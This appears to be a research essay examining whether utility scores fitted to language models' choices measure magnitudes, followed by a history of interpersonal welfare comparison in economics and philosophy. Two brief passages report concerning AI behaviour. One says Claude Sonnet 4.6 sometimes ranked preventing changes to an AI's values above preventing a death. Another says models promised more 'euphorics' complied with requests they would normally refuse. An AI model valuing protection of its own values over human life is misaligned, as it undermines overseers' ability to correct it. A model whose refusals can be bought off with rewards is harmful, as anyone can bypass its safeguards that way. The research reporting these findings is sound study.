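The main evidence for coherent values concerns the order of preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. The fitted scores also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. Cubing the scores would change neither result. Mazeika and colleagues themselves say that coherent preferences fix a utility function only up to an increasing transformation.

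Their lottery test is different because scores that pass it would fail after most increasing transformations. They added lotteries to the list of options, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and used the model's choices to give each lottery its own score. They then compared that score with the probability-weighted average of the scores of its outcomes. If getting nothing scores 0, getting \$100 scores 1 and the coin flip between them scores 0.5, the flip's score equals the average. Cubing all the scores lowers the flip's score to 0.125 but leaves the average at 0.5.

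The average error was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same was true of implicit lotteries, where the model has to supply the probabilities, with a correlation of −0.68 between exam accuracy and error. In one such lottery, the score for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the scores for the individual candidates.

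This is evidence for a cardinal reading because the two methods of spacing outcomes need not agree. Thurstone scores base the spacing on how often the model's choice between two outcomes changes, whereas the expected-utility theorem bases it on how the model ranks gambles against sure things.

The strength of the evidence depends on how badly a wrong scale would have done, and a wrong scale can do quite well. When a lottery's outcomes have similar scores, almost any smooth transformation is nearly linear between them. For example, if two outcomes score 1 and 1.1 and a coin flip between them scores 1.05, cubing all three scores produces an error of only about 2% of the distance between the cubed outcomes. Smaller models also answer less consistently, so some of the improvement with model size may just be less noise. A sharper test would be to compute the error for cubes and other transformations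 too, and check whether the original scores do best.

Mazeika and colleagues ran a related test on 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. If one start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and the endings score 1 and 0, then the starts should score 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' scores came closer to this pattern. As a control, the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, and the fit became much worse. But those probabilities can reverse which start should score higher, so the fit could worsen just because the order was wrong. The control therefore doesn't show that the sizes of the gaps between scores were right in the realistic version.

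### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known numbers from this study are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare outcomes of the form "$N$ units of $X$", where $X$ might be lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a logarithmic curve to the scores for each $X$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

Since $\ln 1=0$, $b_X$ is the score for a single life. One life in Japan then matches $N$ lives in the United States when

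$$N=\exp\!\left(\frac{b_{\text{Japan}}-b_{\text{US}}}{a_{\text{US}}}\right).$$

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the calculated rate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A similar calculation gave about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

An exchange rate can depend only on the order of the scores. If GPT-4o chose ten Americans over one Japanese person exactly half the time, the two outcomes would have equal scores, and any increasing transformation would keep them equal. When the scores would be equal only at a quantity between or beyond those the model compared, the rate also depends on the curve fitted to the scores. Suppose one American life scores 0, a hundred score 4.6 and one Japanese life scores 2.3. The order shows only that the rate is between 1 and 100 American lives per Japanese life. A logarithmic curve through the two American scores puts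 it at 10, a square-root curve at about 30 and a straight line at about 50.

The published rates have better support than that, because the researchers used a range of quantities and report that the logarithmic curve often fits very well. But the formula exponentiates small errors. In their work on individuals' wellbeing, they dropped a curve only if its mean squared error exceeded 0.05, which allows a typical error of 0.22 on scores that run from about −3 to 3. An error of that size changes the exchange rate by a factor of 1.25 if the slope $a$ is 1, and by a factor of 2.1 if the slope is 0.3.

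A rate of ten also doesn't mean that a Japanese life has ten times the score of an American one. On a logarithmic curve, saving 10 lives instead of 1 adds as much to the score as saving 100 instead of 10, so the nine extra people in the first case count for as much as the ninety in the second. This would be absurd as a measure of the welfare of the people saved, because surviving is worth as much to the hundredth person as to the first.

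The logarithmic curve may not describe how the model values lives. A model that compares quantities by their ratio would choose 20 over 10 about as consistently as 200 over 100, and a method that infers gaps in value from choice rates would then produce a logarithmic curve however the model valued the extra lives. The lottery test can check this. If the probability-weighted average of the logarithmic scores also predicts choices between lotteries, the model should be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and a coin flip between saving 1 and saving 100, even though the flip saves 50.5 on average. If it takes the flip, the curve is wrong as a measure of how the model values lives, as a guide to its choices under risk, or both.

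The same study's test of money over time relies less on a curve. It offered models \$1,000 now or a larger sum after a delay of up to 60 months, and looked for the later sum that a model would choose half the time, which is an observed point of indifference. But converting that sum into a discount factor requires an assumption about magnitudes. If \$2,000 in a year matches \$1,000 today, the factor is one half only if \$2,000 is worth twice as much as \$1,000.

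### The same outcomes in different deployment contexts

Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores barely changed when they translated the questions, altered the punctuation or put unrelated programming logs before them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead had models make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before answering. The study covers five models, from a small Llama model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more than 1.2 million decisions, about half of them in a separate experiment on country rankings.

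To test the utilities, they compared every pair among 50 outcomes 20 times in each context. The broad order was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between them. Models ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it, whatever they were writing. The order was less stable within narrower groups. For outcomes about human life, the rank correlation between the two contexts that disagreed most averaged 0.71 across models. About 61% of all outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

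Some of those changes are important. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts. Rescaling can't explain this, because the order changed.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47 between the lowest and highest of the five contexts. The factor ranged from 1.69 for the small Llama model to 3.68 for Claude. They computed each exchange rate as a ratio of two fitted scores, with "no change" fixed at zero, although their abstract describes it as how many lives in one region equal one in another. This differs from the rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life. On a logarithmic curve, multiplying the gap in score between those two lives by 2.47 would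 raise that rate from 10 to about 295.

A ratio of scores is meaningful only if the scores have meaningful gaps and a meaningful zero. The result shows what follows from treating the scores as magnitudes, but it doesn't test whether that treatment is justified. Ratios also become unstable when the lower score is close to zero. If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ moves from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio of $A$ to $B$ halves, although $B$ has hardly moved. This probably helps explain why, on average across models, one pair in ten shifted by a factor of 22 or more. Noise alone will also make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. The average shift between two contexts was smaller, at a factor of 1.55.

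I would expect roughly this pattern, a stable broad order with unstable ratios, if each context stretched the same ranking differently. Real changes in how much the model cares about things would also produce it. Either way, anyone who wants to add the scores has to say which context they came from.

### Whether preferred outcomes affect behavior

If a score measures how strongly a model wants something, offering that thing as a reward should have some effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with seven models. Their fitted utilities looked excellent by the usual standard, predicting 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

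Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third, with everything else the same. Three language models judged the two pieces without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Other experiments varied different parts of the prompt:

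| Prompt tested | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-utility outcome produced no clear improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort produced one in 25. So the models had room to improve, and the judges could detect improvement. The harmful outcomes show that the promised consequence can also affect the models' work. However, the researchers chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and refusing to help with harm is a fairly specific habit.

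This result is strong evidence against reading the scores as strengths of motivation, at least for the quality of written work, because the outcomes came from opposite ends of each ranking, where any effect should have been easiest to find. It doesn't test the spacing of the scores, because cubing them would leave the same outcomes in the top and bottom thirds. A test of spacing would first have to find an effect, then check whether it grew with the gap between scores.

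The result does not show that the scores are meaningless, either. A person can judge that one charity does far more good than another and still write an equally good essay for either. The paper cites a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Scores for a model's own experiences

*AI Wellbeing* applies the same kind of fit, but Ren and colleagues wanted to know how good an experience was for a model, whereas the earlier prompts were about which state of the world it preferred. As the philosopher Iwan Williams describes the method in *Do bots feel bad?*, they inserted transcripts of two conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". They collected such choices from 56 models, using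 images and audio clips as well as conversations.

They also asked for a direct rating of each experience, from 1 for very unhappy to 7 for very happy. Across 42 models, the average correlation between these ratings and the scores fitted to choices was 0.47, and the agreement was stronger in more capable models. This is some evidence that the ratings and choices reflect something in common. But a correlation of 0.47 means one measure accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. The coarse seven-point scale limits how high the correlation could go, but 0.47 is still far too low to confirm the sizes of the gaps between fitted scores.

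Comparisons between bundles of experiences reveal more about gaps in value, and Williams reports that they suggested cardinal structure. If a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its parts, a choice between two bundles can show which of two gaps is larger, much as a choice between policies 1 and 2 would.

### Locating a zero point

Choices between single experiences cannot locate a zero point. Researchers can set one by naming a neutral option, as Trhlik and colleagues did with "no change", or by using the midpoint of the rating scale, where 4 means neither happy nor unhappy. Both methods work only if the model treats that option or midpoint as neutral.

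Bundles can supply a zero without naming one. If value adds, an experience is good when including it improves a bundle and bad when including it makes the bundle worse, which requires only an ordering of bundles. To find where the zero lies on the fitted scale, suppose each score $s$ equals the true value plus an unknown constant $c$. The bundle of $A$ and $B$ then has the score

$$s(AB)=s(A)+s(B)-c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=s(A)+s(B)-s(AB).$$

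If $A$ scores 3, $B$ scores 2 and the bundle scores 4, then $c$ is 1 and the true values are 2 and 1.

The weak point is the assumption that a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its parts. Someone who judges a bundle by its average would give this one a score of 2.5. The formula would then set $c$ at 2.5 and classify $B$ as a bad experience only because it is less good than $A$. People do make retrospective judgments of this kind. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, participants held one hand in painfully cold water for a short spell and for a longer one, which added a slightly milder half-minute to the same short spell. Most chose to repeat the longer one. Averaging can be detected because it makes different pairs imply different values of $c$, so a zero estimated from bundles is trustworthy only if many pairs imply the same value.

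*AI Wellbeing* measures scores from a zero point and gives positive personal reflection +2.30, formatting data +0.50, legal and compliance tasks +0.13, nonsensical input −0.04 and attempts to get around a model's safety training −1.63. When such scores are added up, a small error in the zero point can reverse the ranking of the totals. A hundred data-formatting tasks total 50 and twenty conversations of positive reflection total 46, but if the true zero is 0.1 higher, the totals become 40 and 44.

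The study's headline index avoids most of this. It is the share of a fixed set of interactions that are not confidently negative for a model, so it depends on which side of zero each interaction falls, not on how far. A model with many mildly unpleasant interactions would therefore rank below one with a few terrible ones. Larger models scored worse than smaller ones in the same family. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest among the frontier models and Grok 4.20 scored highest.

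### Whether the scores measure pleasantness

Williams objects that the evidence does not distinguish pleasantness from other reasons a model might prefer one conversation to another. The model might judge that one went better, as a calm chess player can judge a position to be losing without feeling bad about it. Or it might be working out how an assistant in that conversation would feel, which is closer to interpreting a character than to having an experience. Either of these would also produce consistent choices, and the fits establish only that the choices follow a consistent order.

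Ren and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of twelve models. These predicted the models' preferences with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% achieved by scores fitted to the choices themselves. So information about the eventual preference is present before anyone asks for it. This does not rule out a judgment of value, which would be present too, and the researchers did not alter the internal states to see whether behavior changed.

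They also gave models a way to end a conversation, and models used it more in conversations with lower scores. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a bad state makes a model try to escape it. However, the strength of the relationship varied a lot between models, and Williams suggests that a model might instead have learned which topics are inappropriate, and so both end those conversations and report being sad about them. The study did not test whether models try to prolong conversations with higher scores.

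The study's "euphorics", texts and images that the researchers optimized until models strongly preferred them, are harder to dismiss. The optimization used only forced choices, but the euphorics also raised the models' self-ratings and made their responses more positive in tone. Fortune (2026) reports that models exposed to euphorics became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if promised more euphorics. The writing competition showed no such incentive effect. Both findings can be right, because euphorics are extreme stimuli and the behavior they affected was compliance rather than quality. The article also reports the researchers' caveat that the apparent wellbeing may be what models were trained to display.

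In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about measurement and propose three tests for such claims. Several measures should agree, the state should predict behavior outside the setting that produced it, and a model fine-tuned to have a different level of functional welfare should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. These are sensible tests of whether there is a state to measure, but a scale could pass all three if it put items in the right order and got the sizes of the gaps between them wrong.

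The same ambiguity affects human data. Because the ETHICS workers answered for a typical American, an estimator fitted to their judgments learns what people believe about pleasantness. If the spacing between its scores were right, the scores would form a cardinal scale of those beliefs.

### Which results need more than an order

Only the lottery, starting-state and bundle results test the spacing of the scores, and each of these tests could have failed even if the ranking were perfect. They make it plausible that capable language models' choices contain information about magnitudes. The low rate of cycles, the accuracy on held-out choices, the lack of an incentive effect and the use of the stop button are evidence about the order of the scores. An exchange rate also depends only on order if it comes from an observed indifference, but it depends on magnitudes if the missing quantities are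 estimated from a curve.

A stronger test would fit one scale to a model's choices between lotteries and another to its choices between bundles, without assuming a noise distribution for either. The distance correlation that Kaufmann and colleagues proposed could then compare the gaps between options on the two scales, without treating either scale as the true one. Repeating the test in several deployment contexts would show whether the agreement between the scales depends on what the model is doing.

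## Whether one person's welfare can be compared with another's

Lotteries and bundles can at best establish the spacing of one person's scale. Adding Ana's scores to Ben's also requires a view about how many units on his scale equal one unit on hers. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether such a view can be justified.

William Stanley Jevons built *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) on quantities of pleasure and pain, but he declined to compare the feelings of different people. "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind," he wrote. He argued that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that nobody could discover the difference if it applied equally to every feeling. If all of Ana's pleasures and pains were three times as strong as Ben's, she would still rank situations as he does, accept the same gambles and give up the same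 things to avoid a toothache.

Francis Edgeworth was more hopeful about comparing people's welfare. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he took the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as a unit, treated all such increases as equal, and imagined an instrument that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. He also saw that comparisons might not favor equality, because if some people get more pleasure than others from any given income, maximizing total pleasure requires giving them more income.

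### Robbins's argument

Many early twentieth-century economists defended redistribution by appealing to diminishing marginal utility, the principle that an extra pound matters less to a person the more they already have. They concluded that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor man raises total satisfaction. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature & Significance of Economic Science*, objected that the principle is about one person at different incomes. It implies that the rich man would get more from a pound if he were poorer, but not that the poor man gets more from it than the rich man does.

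His wider argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientific claims about satisfaction must rest on observation or introspection.
2. Observation shows what people choose, and therefore how each person ranks the alternatives. It can also show the state of their blood, but that is a test of blood and not of satisfaction.
3. Introspection shows each person only their own satisfaction.
4. So neither source shows whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Asking them doesn't help, because each might claim to get more.
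5. The case for moving the pound needs exactly that comparison.
6. The case therefore depends on an assumption from outside economic science, usually that people in similar circumstances are equally capable of satisfaction.

Robbins's 1938 article *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* explains how he came to this view. He had read a story about an Indian official who tried to explain Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not think of a way to prove him wrong.

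The step from premises 2 and 3 to premise 4 is doubtful. Observation alone and introspection alone may each fail to reveal Ben's feelings, but people can combine the two. Ana knows how a burn feels to her and sees Ben behave as she does when burned. Robbins needs a reason why she cannot infer anything from this about how much the burn hurts him.

### Meaningless, unverifiable or a value judgment

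Readers have drawn three different conclusions from this argument, and each needs a different reply.

Some conclude that comparisons are meaningless, so that "Ana is in more pain than Ben" is neither true nor false. Murray Rothbard held a view of this kind. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), he rejected even an ethical assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, because "equal" has no meaning without a unit of satisfaction. Robbins did not go this far. An article on Mises Wire points out that his 1938 comment does not rule out comparisons as meaningless. In that comment he described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism", which counts each person as one. He could hardly have done so if he thought comparing people's happiness made no sense.

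Another conclusion is that comparisons are true or false but nobody can verify them. This fits the Brahmin story best, because the Brahmin makes a claim about how much happiness he gets, and neither side can produce evidence that the other must accept.

The remaining conclusion is that comparisons are value judgments. Robbins says that the justification for assuming equality is more ethical than scientific, but that assumption can mean two things. It can be the factual claim that people get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, or the value judgment that policy should treat people as if they did. Someone could accept the value judgment while believing that the factual claim is false. Robbins moves from the factual claim to the value judgment because he thinks nobody can check whether the factual claim is true.

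Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, distinguishes economists who agreed that comparisons are normative but still used them to guide policy from those who considered them part of scientific economics. *Values in Economic Science* describes a third response, the New Welfare Economics, which emerged in 1939 and tried to do without comparisons. A change passes its best-known test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay. For example, a project that gains a millionaire \$1,100 and costs a poor tenant \$1,000 passes.

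Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, reply that this test still compares people's well-being, since using it amounts to assuming that an extra dollar changes everyone's well-being by the same amount. Treating everyone's dollars as equal is also far less plausible than treating people in similar circumstances as roughly equal.

### Evidence from behavior and circumstances

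Ian Little replied to Robbins in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950) that comparisons of happiness are ordinary factual judgments. When we say that one neighbor is happier than another, we go by how they look and behave, what they say, and what we know about their characters and circumstances. Someone who disagrees will mention other facts of the same kind, perhaps that the cheerful neighbor cries when visitors leave, whereas people don't argue this way about pure matters of value.

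His reply is a good answer to the claim that comparisons are meaningless, because it describes how people use them and what counts for or against them. It also shows that some comparisons are well supported. Greaves and Lederman describe a donor who gives \$5 toward a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. The donor loses far less than the child can expect to gain, and he gives because he believes this.

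But ordinary evidence leaves the amounts vague. Nobody could say whether the child's expected gain is a hundred or ten thousand times the donor's loss. A utilitarian doesn't need to know the ratio to decide whether one donor should help one child, but does need to know it when the alternative is a smaller benefit for five thousand other people. Pivato's *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010) models this vagueness with an incomplete ranking of "psychophysical states", in which some pairs of people in some conditions are comparable and others are not.

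John Harsanyi gave a more systematic reply in 1955, in the paper with his aggregation theorem. He argued that if two people are alike in every relevant way that we can observe, good scientific practice rejects the hypothesis that they feel differently as unwarranted. Jevons's thousandfold difference would be one such hypothesis. Harsanyi concluded that comparisons of utility between people are factual claims supported by principles of inductive reasoning.

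The best answer to the claim that comparisons between people cannot be verified is that they rely on the same kind of inference as the belief that other people feel pain at all. We never observe another person's pain, so we infer it from their similarity to us. The inference that their pain from a burn is roughly as bad as ours is less certain, but a skeptic who accepts the first inference and rejects the second has to explain how they differ in kind.

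The inference is weaker the less alike two people are. If Ana shouts when a dentist drills her tooth and Ben sits quietly through the same procedure, Ana may be in more pain or may just be more expressive. Deciding which is true requires general knowledge of how pain, temperament and behavior are related, and Harsanyi's principle does not provide it.

How hard people try to get something is also imperfect evidence of how much they would benefit from it. Pigou, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), distinguishes between how strongly people desire something and how much satisfaction they get from it. People can desire things that disappoint them, and some pleasures motivate people more than others that are equally great. So even a reliable comparison of how much Ana and Ben want something might not show who would benefit more.

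### The impartial observer and extended sympathy

Harsanyi had proposed another way of making comparisons in 1953 and developed it in his 1977 book *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium*. Imagine an observer who must choose between social arrangements with an equal chance of ending up as anyone in the society. The observer would get that person's circumstances and also their tastes. Write $v(x,i)$ for the observer's utility for living the life of person $i$ under arrangement $x$. With $n$ people, an observer who satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms ranks arrangements by

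$$\frac{1}{n}\big[v(x,1)+v(x,2)+\dots+v(x,n)\big].$$

For a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as the total. It also provides a shared unit, because one person's preferences over gambles now cover everyone's lives.

In 1963, Kenneth Arrow discussed a related idea called extended sympathy. Such a judgment ranks being Ana in one situation against being Ben in another. These rankings show who is better off, but not by how much, so a utilitarian would still need gambles over lives or direct judgments about which improvement is larger. Philosophers now use "extended preferences" for preferences over pairs that consist of a situation and a person living in it.

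The difficulty is that observers may disagree. Suppose a town can build a library, which Ana prefers, or a gym, which Ben prefers. These are two observers' utilities for the four possible lives:

| | Ana, library | Ana, gym | Ben, library | Ben, gym | Average, library | Average, gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Observer 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

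Both observers are impartial and respect Ana's and Ben's own preferences, but Observer 1 chooses the library and Observer 2 chooses the gym. Being impartial about which person you will be does not determine how much Ben's preference matters compared with Ana's.

Harsanyi thought that, with enough information, observers would agree on how to rank lives. He proposed that the description of each life include the causes of the person's preferences, such as genes and upbringing. An observer would then consider having an adventurous life, a taste for adventure and the history that produced the taste. Once the description includes every cause of disagreement, he argued, nothing is left to make observers rank the lives differently. Arrow reached a similar conclusion by counting the ability to enjoy wine, as well as the wine itself, among the goods a person receives.

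### Why a cause of preference is not an object of preference

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows what goes wrong with the argument from causes. In one of his examples, a person's preferences between comfort $c$ and excitement $e$ depend on age $t$. Either of these functions represents them:

$$U=\frac{t}{100}\ln c+\left(1-\frac{t}{100}\right)\ln e, \qquad V=\ln c+\left(\frac{100}{t}-1\right)\ln e.$$

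At any age, $V$ is $U$ multiplied by $100/t$, so the two functions rank combinations of comfort and excitement identically. But for someone with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, $U$ rises from 3.77 at age 20 to 3.85 at age 40, while $V$ falls from 18.85 to 9.63. Age causes the preferences in this example, but neither function represents a preference about age, so we can't conclude from $U$ that the person wants to be older or from $V$ that they want to be younger.

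Harsanyi makes the same mistake with lives. One function can represent everyone's extended preferences if it includes the causes that shape each observer, but it then represents a different ranking for each set of causes. Adding those causes to the lives being compared does not free observers from their influence. Broome prefers an academic's life with an academic's values to a financial adviser's life with a financial adviser's values, and he expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. He knows that as an adviser he wouldn't value knowledge as he does now, but his present values determine which life he prefers.

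Broome also considers a subtler argument for agreement. If Broome had all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of his own personality would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for him as it is for Ben. The same is true of any other observer. So if people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must all rank such lives the same way. Broome rejects only the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. Ben's life cannot be better than Ana's just because Broome prefers it, and rational, well-informed people may give different weights to knowledge and money.

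He is sure that some lives are better than others, so he infers that comparisons are possible but need a basis other than preferences. In *Extended preferences* (1998) he treats the failure to derive comparisons from preferences as a reason to reject ordinalism, the view that information about well-being can come only from preferences.

### Caring about someone instead of imagining being them

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, finds a different problem in Harsanyi's account, which relies on what Harsanyi called "imaginative empathy". In Adler's example, a woman named Sue Dean, born in 1980, has to compare a possible life of Cleopatra's with a possible life of Shakespeare's. To do this by empathy, she must imagine having been born in the first century BC and in the sixteenth century AD. But if roughly when a person was born is essential to who they are,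 Sue Dean could not have been born in either century.

She could leave out the impossible attributes, but those attributes might affect how good the lives are. She could treat the lives as fiction, but people often prefer dramatic stories to contented ones. Or she could imagine having forgotten who she is, but then she would lack information she needs to examine her own preferences.

Even if an observer could imagine being someone else, she might prefer a life for reasons unrelated to how good it is for the person living it. Adler describes a society of five people with incomes from \$20,000 to \$100,000. A strictly impartial observer might not care whether she is the richest or the poorest of them, since the distribution is the same either way. Her indifference wouldn't mean that the two are equally well off.

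Adler replaces empathy with sympathy, by which he means care and concern for a person. To compare two of Cleopatra's possible lives, an observer, Sue, asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. This does not work for comparing Cleopatra with Shakespeare, because nobody can care only about one person and only about another at the same time. So for comparisons between people, Adler has observers judge directly who is better off. Under one rule he suggests, a comparison is accepted only if all observers agree.

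Greaves and Lederman think he gives up on empathy too easily. They note that people have beliefs and preferences about themselves that are not about a named individual. David Lewis discussed the example of Heimson, a deluded man who believes that he is David Hume. Heimson can believe this without believing the absurd claim that Heimson is Hume. In the same way, Sue can prefer being Cleopatra to being Shakespeare without thinking that Sue Dean could have been either. She can have this preference while knowing who she is, just as a patient can prefer to be cured while knowing that no cure will come.

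They also object that a judgment about who is better off is a belief rather than a preference, so it cannot ground comparisons in preferences. Adler accepts that his account explains well-being partly in terms of beliefs about well-being, and compares this to explaining redness by what looks red to normal observers. The objection matters less for designing an estimator than for a theory of what well-being is, because designers can use judgments as evidence without claiming that the judgments make the comparisons true.

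### Why extended preferences conflict with people's own preferences

Greaves and Lederman's main objection is that extended preferences conflict with the view they were meant to preserve, that what is better for people depends on their own preferences. Greaves and Lederman use two characters based on Broome's example. Olga values intellectual achievement and would rather be an academic than a banker, while Neil values high earnings and has the opposite preference.

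To see the clash, suppose everyone agrees that Neil would be the more gifted academic and Olga the more successful banker. Everyone would therefore rather be Neil the academic than Olga the academic, and rather be Olga the banker than Neil the banker. A theory that respects both unanimous extended preferences and each person's preferences about their own life must then accept four claims:

- Neil the academic is better off than Olga the academic, because everyone agrees.
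- Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, because Olga prefers it.
- Olga the banker is better off than Neil the banker, because everyone agrees.
- Neil the banker is better off than Neil the academic, because Neil prefers it.

These claims form a cycle, so no scores can fit them, even though each person's extended preferences are consistent. Olga ranks the academic lives above the banking lives even when she imagines having Neil's tastes, because she thinks little of those tastes, and Neil does the reverse.

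Harsanyi avoided such circles with his principle of acceptance, which requires every observer to rank Ben's possible lives as Ben ranks them. Greaves and Lederman see no reason why rational, informed people would have to follow it. Someone can respect Petra's right to order meat and still think he would rather eat fish if he were Petra and had her tastes.

A defender could add that rational people prefer whatever is better. If people still disagree after this idealization, most lives become incomparable. One informed person who considers education a curse would prevent an educated life from counting as better than an otherwise similar uneducated one. If the idealization removes all disagreement, the explanation becomes circular, because one life is better if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

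Greaves and Lederman suggest two alternatives. One bases comparisons on the structure of each person's ranking, as in the rule Daniel Hausman discussed, which assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. The other treats it as a basic fact that one person can want something more than another does. People ordinarily talk this way, as when they say that one child wants the last scoop of ice cream more than another, but this does not explain how to measure the difference.

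Caradonna and Raines also do without extended preferences. They call people's utilities comparable if $t$ extra units of some common good raise each person's utility by $t$. The good can be a physical commodity or a more abstract change in everyone's situation. This gives a precise meaning to "the same unit". But several goods may qualify, and the resulting totals can rank policies differently. Caradonna and Raines say that the choice between these goods must be made on economic or ethical grounds, which is close to what Robbins said about assuming equality.

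### Treating everybody as a typical person

When annotators judge the welfare of a typical person, they fill in whatever a description leaves out, and they are instructed to fill it in the same way for everybody. A pooled estimator trained on these judgments therefore compares people by applying Harsanyi's assumption that similar people feel alike, whether or not the people are similar.

Suppose a dentist has one dose of anesthetic and two patients, Ana and Ben, who each need a tooth drilled. Ana is very sensitive to pain and Ben is not. To see what the estimator misses, assume that Robbins is wrong and that their welfare has a common scale:

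| | Without anesthetic | With anesthetic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator's score for either patient | −6 | −1 | 5 |
| Ana's welfare | −10 | −1 | 9 |
| Ben's welfare | −2 | −1 | 1 |

If the description omits Ana's and Ben's sensitivity, the estimator puts total welfare at −7 whoever gets the dose. The actual total is −3 if Ana gets it and −11 if Ben does. If giving it to Ben also saved him a short walk worth 0.5, the estimator would rank giving it to Ben higher, and following that ranking would make total welfare 7.5 lower than giving the dose to Ana.

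The estimator's scores are not necessarily wrong here. A dentist who knew that one patient was sensitive, but not which, should expect a gain of 5 from treating either. Scoring people alike is reasonable when nobody has information that distinguishes them and the common score is the average for people who fit the description. But a typical person's welfare may differ from the average. If nine patients in ten had a welfare of −2 without anesthetic and the tenth had −42, the average would be −6. Giving all ten the typical score of −2 would put their total at −20 when it is really −60.

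Differences in taste are easier to detect. Suppose the estimator scores an evening at the opera 3 and an evening at home 0, but Ben would much rather stay at home. His choices contradict the ranking, so testing the estimator on his comparisons would reveal the problem.

Pain sensitivity is harder to establish from choices. Ana might give up two concerts to avoid the drilling, while Ben would not give up one. This shows that pain matters more to her, relative to concerts, than it does to him, which could be because she feels pain more or because she enjoys concerts less. If all her feelings were stronger than his in the same proportion, her choices would not show it, as Jevons pointed out.

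If the description does show that Ana is very sensitive to pain and Ben is not, the estimator can give them different scores. Whether the gap between those scores is meaningful depends on what annotators compared.

If each training pair contains two situations of the same person, the comparisons establish only how Ana's situations rank against each other and how Ben's rank against each other. Dividing all of Ana's scores in the table by 10 would preserve their order but reduce her gain from 9 to 0.9, slightly less than Ben's. Broome's point about age also applies here, because Ana's sensitivity shapes her scores and no comparison shows how they relate to Ben's.

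Annotators could instead compare Ana's situations with Ben's. If they say that Ana is worse off than Ben without anesthetic and equally well off with it, the order alone implies that she gains more. But suppose the same dose could treat either Ana or two patients like Ben. With the welfare figures in the table, treating Ana still produces the larger total gain, 9 compared with 2. If welfare without anesthetic were −3 for Ana and −2.9 for Ben, the order would be the same, but treating the two patients like Ben would produce the larger total gain, 3.8 compared with 2. Annotators would have to judge the sizes of the gains too, because the same order is consistent with either result.

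Including personal details also makes the instruction ambiguous. Annotators might imagine a typical person having a tooth drilled, or a typical person among those who are very sensitive to pain. Only the second reading uses the personal details. An annotator who finds opera dull may also undervalue an opera lover's evening, much as Olga undervalues a banker's success. Designers can check for this by asking opera lovers to rank their own evenings and comparing those rankings with the estimator's. That check cannot show whether an opera lover gains more from an evening out than a football fan does.

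### Whether accurate predictions would answer Robbins

The accuracy figures for ETHICS are not evidence for or against Robbins's argument, because its annotators ranked both scenarios in each pair for the same typical person. A model could get every pair right without comparing different people. A dataset that asked whether Ana or Ben is worse off would be more relevant.

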